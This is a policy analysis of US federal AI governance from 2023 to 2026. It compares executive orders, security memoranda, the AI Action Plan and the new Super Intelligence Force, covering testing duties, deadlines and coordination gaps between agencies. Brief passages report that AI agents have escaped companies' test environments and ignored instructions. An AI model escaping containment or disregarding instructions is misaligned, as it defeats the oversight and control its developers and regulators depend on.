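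The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gave agencies widely varying tasks. The Treasury had 150 days to publish advice for banks on AI and cybersecurity. The Energy Department had 270 days to plan tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Commerce had to make developers of the largest models report their training plans, their protection against theft and the results of their own safety tests. The order encouraged independent regulators such as the FTC to help but did not bind them.

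Biden's second list, known as NSM-25, came a year later and dealt with national security. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI* counted 30 tasks with explicit deadlines and dozens without. The memorandum assigned work to more than 30 departments and agencies, including some not on its list of recipients.

Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) on 24 October, 88 days before he left office. Most of its deadlines fell after he left, including those for the NSA and the Energy Department to develop classified tests. The memorandum also called for yearly progress reports from seven bodies for at least five years. The first reports were due on 21 July 2025, but by then one of the seven, the US Agency for International Development, had closed. Trump left the memorandum formally in force until June 2026, but nobody seems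 to have published how many of its tasks the agencies completed.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 has more than 90 policy actions. The three presidential advisers who signed it, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, presented these as "policy recommendations" for the administration to carry out. Many actions name a lead agency, but hardly any have a deadline, and the plan sets up no system for reporting progress. Congress asked about the plan at a hearing in January 2026, and the House Science Committee (2026) prepared a briefing for the hearing on what the NSF, NIST and CAISI do.

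The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, began with a much shorter list. Its main task is to write a report that may recommend work for the agencies.

| | Executive Order 14110 | NSM-25 | AI Action Plan | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2023 | October 2024 | July 2025 | October 2026 |
| Tasks | 150, by Stanford's count | 30 with deadlines, dozens without | More than 90 | One main report, an incident reporting system and follow-up on the Accord |
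| Agencies | More than 50 | More than 30 | No official count | Leaders from four agencies |
| Deadlines | Mostly within a year | 30 to 540 days | Hardly any | 120 days, to about 12 February 2027 |
| Who tracked progress | White House AI Council; Stanford from outside | The President's national security adviser, through yearly reports | No tracker named in the plan | The President and his chief of staff |
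| Reported done | More than 100 tasks after a year, by the White House's count | No public count | No full public count | Main report not yet due |
| What ended it | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 | Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026 | Still in force | Still at work |

A short list can help, since an agency with 20 new duties may do the easiest ones first. But the Action Plan sets no deadlines, so it is much harder to tell whether it is on track than it was with Biden's order.

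### Testing before release, from one plan to the next

Almost all of these documents propose, in some form, that someone should test models before the public can use them. The table also includes Trump's June 2026 order, which set up the NSA's classified hacking test.

| Document | Who leads | Who is consulted or helps | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | NIST writes guidance and developers run the tests; the Energy Department builds its own tools | Energy and Homeland Security help with the guidance | Commerce decides which models developers must report on; developers decide on release |
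| NSM-25 | The AI Safety Institute for unclassified tests; the NSA for classified hacking tests; Energy for nuclear tests | The three coordinate with one another | Developers decide whether to take part and when to release |
| AI Action Plan | CAISI | Agencies that know about hacking and weapons | Developers, as before |
| Executive Order 14409 | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | NIST, the science adviser and the White House Chief of Staff | The NSA's director decides which models are covered; developers decide on release |
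| Super Intelligence Force | No lead named for testing so far | Developers and outside groups | No new decision-maker so far |

All five plans left the decision to release a model with its developer. NIST's role changed the most. NIST and its testing unit had leading roles in the first three plans, but under Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, NIST is only consulted.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, describes a similar move. He says Biden sent frontier testing through a civilian standards body, while Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, brings it inside the national security agencies. This account overstates the change, because Biden's memorandum had already given classified hacking tests to the NSA and left each agency to judge the AI it planned to use for national security. In the same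 piece, Michael Horowitz, a former Defense Department official, finds more continuity than change in the new memorandum.

The bigger loss was the rules for sharing test results. Under NSM-25, any agency that tested a model for safety had to share the results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. If an agency found a serious danger, the institute would tell the developer. NSPM-11 has no equivalent rules, and the White House did not address it to the Commerce Department. In it, the White House asks agencies to coordinate their dealings with AI companies "when practicable". CAISI may still hear about results through the taskforce of experts that it convenes, but only if the other agencies choose to share them.

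Developers now deal with several parts of the government at once. In May 2026, CAISI announced its three new testing agreements. The same month, the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A company with both kinds of agreement could face questions about the same model from CAISI, the NSA and a military buyer.

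### What agencies finished, and how well

The earliest systematic evidence comes from *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), in which Lawrence, Cui and Ho of Stanford studied two executive orders and a law on AI from 2019 and 2020. They went through the texts line by line and looked for public evidence that agencies had met each of 45 requirements. They could confirm fewer than 40% (at most 17). Almost half of the agencies they checked had not published the required lists of how they used AI, including some that plainly did use it.

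The true figure was probably higher, because agencies may have done some of the other work without publishing it. But a requirement to publish a list is a good test, because an agency can hardly meet it without outsiders being able to see the list.

Stanford researchers then built a public tracker for Executive Order 14110. The White House announced in January 2024 that agencies had finished everything due in the first 90 days. The researchers could not confirm every task from public records, partly because some tasks produced only private reports or contracts. A year after the order was issued, the White House reported that agencies had completed more than 100 tasks, all on schedule. That would be about two-thirds of the 150 tasks Stanford counted, if both counted tasks the same way.

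The Government Accountability Office (GAO) gives some support to these claims. In September 2024 it reported that agencies had fully carried out all 13 of the order's management and hiring tasks that it examined. Those tasks, such as setting up a council or issuing guidance, were fairly easy to verify. Agencies seemed to follow this order better than the earlier ones, and a White House council with a schedule is a plausible reason.

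Executive Order 14110 gave the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure 90 days to assess how AI might endanger their sectors, such as energy, water and banking. All of them sent their assessments to the Department of Homeland Security. In its next review, in December 2024, the GAO checked the quality of these assessments against six basic steps of risk assessment and found that none fully covered all six.

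The assessments identified uses of AI in each sector, but most did not fully identify the risks, and none properly measured both how likely a harm was and how bad it would be. For example, an assessment might list the risk that an AI system could misjudge demand for electricity, without indicating whether that would happen weekly or once in a century. An official reading it could not tell whether to spend money on that problem or another.

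Agencies told the GAO that 90 days was too short. The GAO also blamed the Department of Homeland Security for leaving some of the steps out of its instructions. The department issued a better template in August 2024, but the new version still had gaps. Trump revoked the order about a month after the GAO's report, shortly before a second round of assessments was due. In the order's next stage, officials were to take steps to make safety guidelines for infrastructure compulsory, but this does not seem to have produced any binding rules.

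In September 2025, the GAO used laws, executive orders and official guidance to identify 94 government-wide AI requirements and ten executive branch groups that advised on AI or oversaw it. Many of the requirements concern agencies' own use of AI, so the total is a poor measure of work on frontier safety. Still, the number of requirements and groups helps explain why an official might struggle to say who is responsible for what. Congress and the White House have created more groups since then.

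### Where shared work breaks down

Sometimes two bodies do much the same job. In December 2025, US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) created a committee in the Defense Department to study where AI is heading and what risks it brings. The committee's report is due by 31 January 2027, and the Super Intelligence Force's report on AI risks is due about 12 days later. The first report concentrates on military matters, while the second covers the whole country. But both will need the same few experts in the same winter, and nobody seems to have the job of reconciling the reports if they disagree.

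A worse problem is that no agency is clearly responsible for classified tests of whether models could help with chemical and biological weapons. NSM-25 directed the Energy Department to set up a pilot project for these tests, but NSPM-11 cancelled NSM-25, and its public text does not reassign the task. The NSA's new test covers only hacking. CAISI studies biological risks and its agreements allow classified testing, but no public document makes it responsible for the classified tests. NSPM-11 also called for a secret annex, which might assign the job. HHS, which has many of the government's biologists, was not among NSPM-11's 15 recipients.

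A clearly assigned task can still lack funding. NSPM-11 directed White House officials to plan a test range for national security uses of AI, "subject to the availability of appropriations". A secure range would be useful now that agents have escaped from several companies' test environments, but the memorandum can't fund one. The government's clearinghouse for software flaws has the same funding problem.

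Deadlines rarely allow enough time for consultation. NSPM-11 gave the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) 120 days to start setting up a reserve of outside AI experts. The director had to coordinate with Homeland Security and consult seven other named officials, as well as the relevant intelligence agencies. In practice they would review a draft at the same time, but a serious objection from one could send a revised draft back to all of them. This is probably why the memorandum required OPM only to "initiate efforts" by the deadline.

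Secrecy can prevent agencies from sharing results. Under NSM-25, the AI Safety Institute was supposed to tell developers about dangers that any agency discovered. But if the Energy Department had found that a model gave correct advice on a secret step in building a warhead, most of the institute's staff and most of the developer's employees could not have read the finding. Energy's weapons agency avoided this problem by writing a shareable list of warning signs for Anthropic, but that took months of work with one company, so it isn't a quick way to handle an urgent finding about a new model.

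Agencies also use different thresholds. Under Executive Order 14110, a company that trained a model on genetic sequences with 10²⁴ operations would have had to report it to Commerce, because the order set an initial threshold of 10²³ operations for biological models. The same model would fall far below the order's general threshold of 10²⁶, which the Hawley and Blumenthal bill also uses. It would fall outside NSM-25's main testing programme, which was for general-purpose models near the cutting edge, and the NSA's test would cover it only if it could hack. Each threshold makes sense for its own purpose, but together they let a potentially dangerous biological model pass without anyone having to examine it.

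Finally, a new president can cancel the work. Biden based the reporting duty for large models on a part of the Defense Production Act that lets the government collect information from industry. Commerce first surveyed companies, then in September 2024 proposed a permanent rule requiring developers to report every quarter. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order. Developers briefly had to give the government their safety test results, but under the current scheme they can decline.

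After Trump revoked the presidential order, NIST's guidance on generative AI remained in use, and the testing unit continued with a new name and new priorities. Both had staff and an existing agency behind them. The reporting duty, which relied on the order and a proposed rule, ended with the revocation.

### Lead agencies, coordinators, agreements and mergers

Giving one agency the lead makes it easier to know whom to blame, and would have settled who runs classified biological tests. But the lead agency has to be good at the job. When Homeland Security led the infrastructure assessments, its incomplete instructions weakened the work of every agency that followed them. A lead agency also can't order other departments to hand over staff or secrets unless Congress or the President gives it that power.

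A White House coordinator can do more about reluctant departments, because the President can tell their leaders to cooperate. In their 2012 article on agencies with overlapping duties, Freeman and Rossi thought the President was well placed to make agencies work together. The record of Executive Order 14110 supports them on speed but is less encouraging on quality, since a White House office can easily see that a report has arrived but may lack the staff to judge it.

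Coordinators are also temporary, so an agency that disagrees with one may only need to wait. Clayton is Trump's second AI czar (the informal title for the official in charge of AI policy), following David Sacks, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Biden's AI Council ended with his presidency.

Written agreements cost less than a coordinator and can outlast one. Two agencies could agree on which of them receives a model, who runs each test, how quickly they share the results, and what they may tell a developer without security clearance. Freeman and Rossi saw a lot of promise in such agreements, but courts can rarely enforce them, and agencies often don't publish them or check whether they work. Either side can also stop cooperating if its leaders change. Publishing the agreement, apart from its secret parts, would at least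 let Congress notice if that happened.

Freeman and Rossi also recommended joint rules. Their best-known example is from 2010, when the Environmental Protection Agency and the Transportation Department set matching standards for cars' greenhouse gas emissions and fuel economy, so that carmakers could meet both agencies' requirements with the same vehicles. Freeman had worked on the policy in the White House, so she was not a neutral judge of it, but it did solve a real conflict. The approach would not transfer easily to frontier AI. Both of those agencies already had laws that let them regulate cars, whereas AI developers could ignore a joint rule from CAISI and the NSA.

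A new AI agency could have its own law, budget and staff, but it would need years to recruit people and get them security clearances. It would still depend on the Energy Department for nuclear secrets and on the NSA for hacking techniques. When Congress combined 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, many of their disagreements continued inside the new department. A new agency would make most sense if Congress wanted to license AI models, since no existing body has that job, but it would be a slow way to get two agencies to share test results.

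Freeman and Rossi argued that overlap, which all these remedies treat as a fault, can be useful. They said that agencies with different expertise can catch one another's mistakes, and that companies find it harder to win over several regulators than one. Suppose CAISI's tests and the NSA's tests each miss a dangerous ability 20% of the time. If their misses were independent, both would miss it only 4% of the time. The real benefit would be smaller, since the two agencies might use similar questions or overlook the same new technique.

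A second tester also provides some protection if the first loses its director or its permission to publish, as CAISI did in 2026. The extra burden falls partly on developers, who have to protect an unreleased model in two places and answer two sets of questions. That seems justified for dangers as serious as biological weapons, but one agency is probably enough for routine tests of accuracy. In either case, the agencies need to know about each other's work so they can compare results and correct each other's mistakes.

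### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump chose senior officials to lead the fourth attempt, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of OPM. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

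Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, which lists Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In 2023, Biden's order could only encourage the FTC to help, but the agency's chairman, Ferguson, is now one of the people in charge.

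The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started the 120 days. Press accounts of the charter describe a broad report on AI's risks and opportunities, including cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The work also covers dangers to banks, farms, transport, emergency services and the water supply. This is a lot of work for four months, especially because each of the leaders has another full-time job.

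To help with this, the task force asked the President's outside science advisers for a separate study. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the study will cover three subjects: cybersecurity and infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with military uses; and "model control and accountability". The third is closest to the problem of agents that escape or ignore instructions. It had no obvious place in Trump's June order, which concentrated on hacking.

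While Michael works on incident reporting, Clayton and Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a group that follows up on the Accord, according to Stan. On 3 December, companies accepted dates for hiring auditors and setting standards, which is the clearest sign of progress so far. It also shows that a task force can get companies to put dates on promises they have already made, without a new law.

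The charter's wording on legal powers could limit the report. According to Cybernews, citing the Wall Street Journal, the task force will recommend ways to strengthen the government's response "under existing authorities". Hindustan Times reported that the task force will also consider whether AI companies should have a legal duty to disclose breaches and hacks. Both accounts can be true because the task force can recommend a law that it has no power to make. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the Frontier Act, objected that the initiative lacks a lasting strategy backed by Congress's authority. The order and memorandum that Trump cancelled had the same weakness.

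Clayton, who used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, has pointed to it and the Federal Reserve as models for managing risk through dialogue with companies. But banks talk to the Federal Reserve knowing that it can demand their records and impose penalties, and AI developers have much less reason to worry about a task force.

The four leaders' expertise is an odd match for the subjects they have chosen. Intelligence and defence are well represented, so the task force should easily get advice on hacking. The FTC has experience with deceptive companies, and OPM can help with hiring. None of the four comes from Commerce, which contains CAISI; Energy, which has the nuclear weapons laboratories; HHS, which has most of the government's disease specialists; or Homeland Security, which contains CISA.

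Officials from these departments may attend meetings or help write the report, and the task force has said it will coordinate with Homeland Security. But those officials would not have a vice chair's power to insist on a warning or object to an assignment. This matters most for biosecurity, which is one of the three subjects of the science advisers' study even though no health official is among the leaders. It also matters for model testing, because CAISI's staff have spent three years learning to do it.

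A small example came on 3 December, when the task force and the companies repeated a government assessment that recent AI discoveries do "not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). NIST sets the encryption standards that civilian agencies and many companies follow, so the public would have more reason to trust that reassurance if NIST had helped to deliver it. Trump chose the four leaders himself, so he could add one from Commerce and another from HHS without Congress before the report is due in February.
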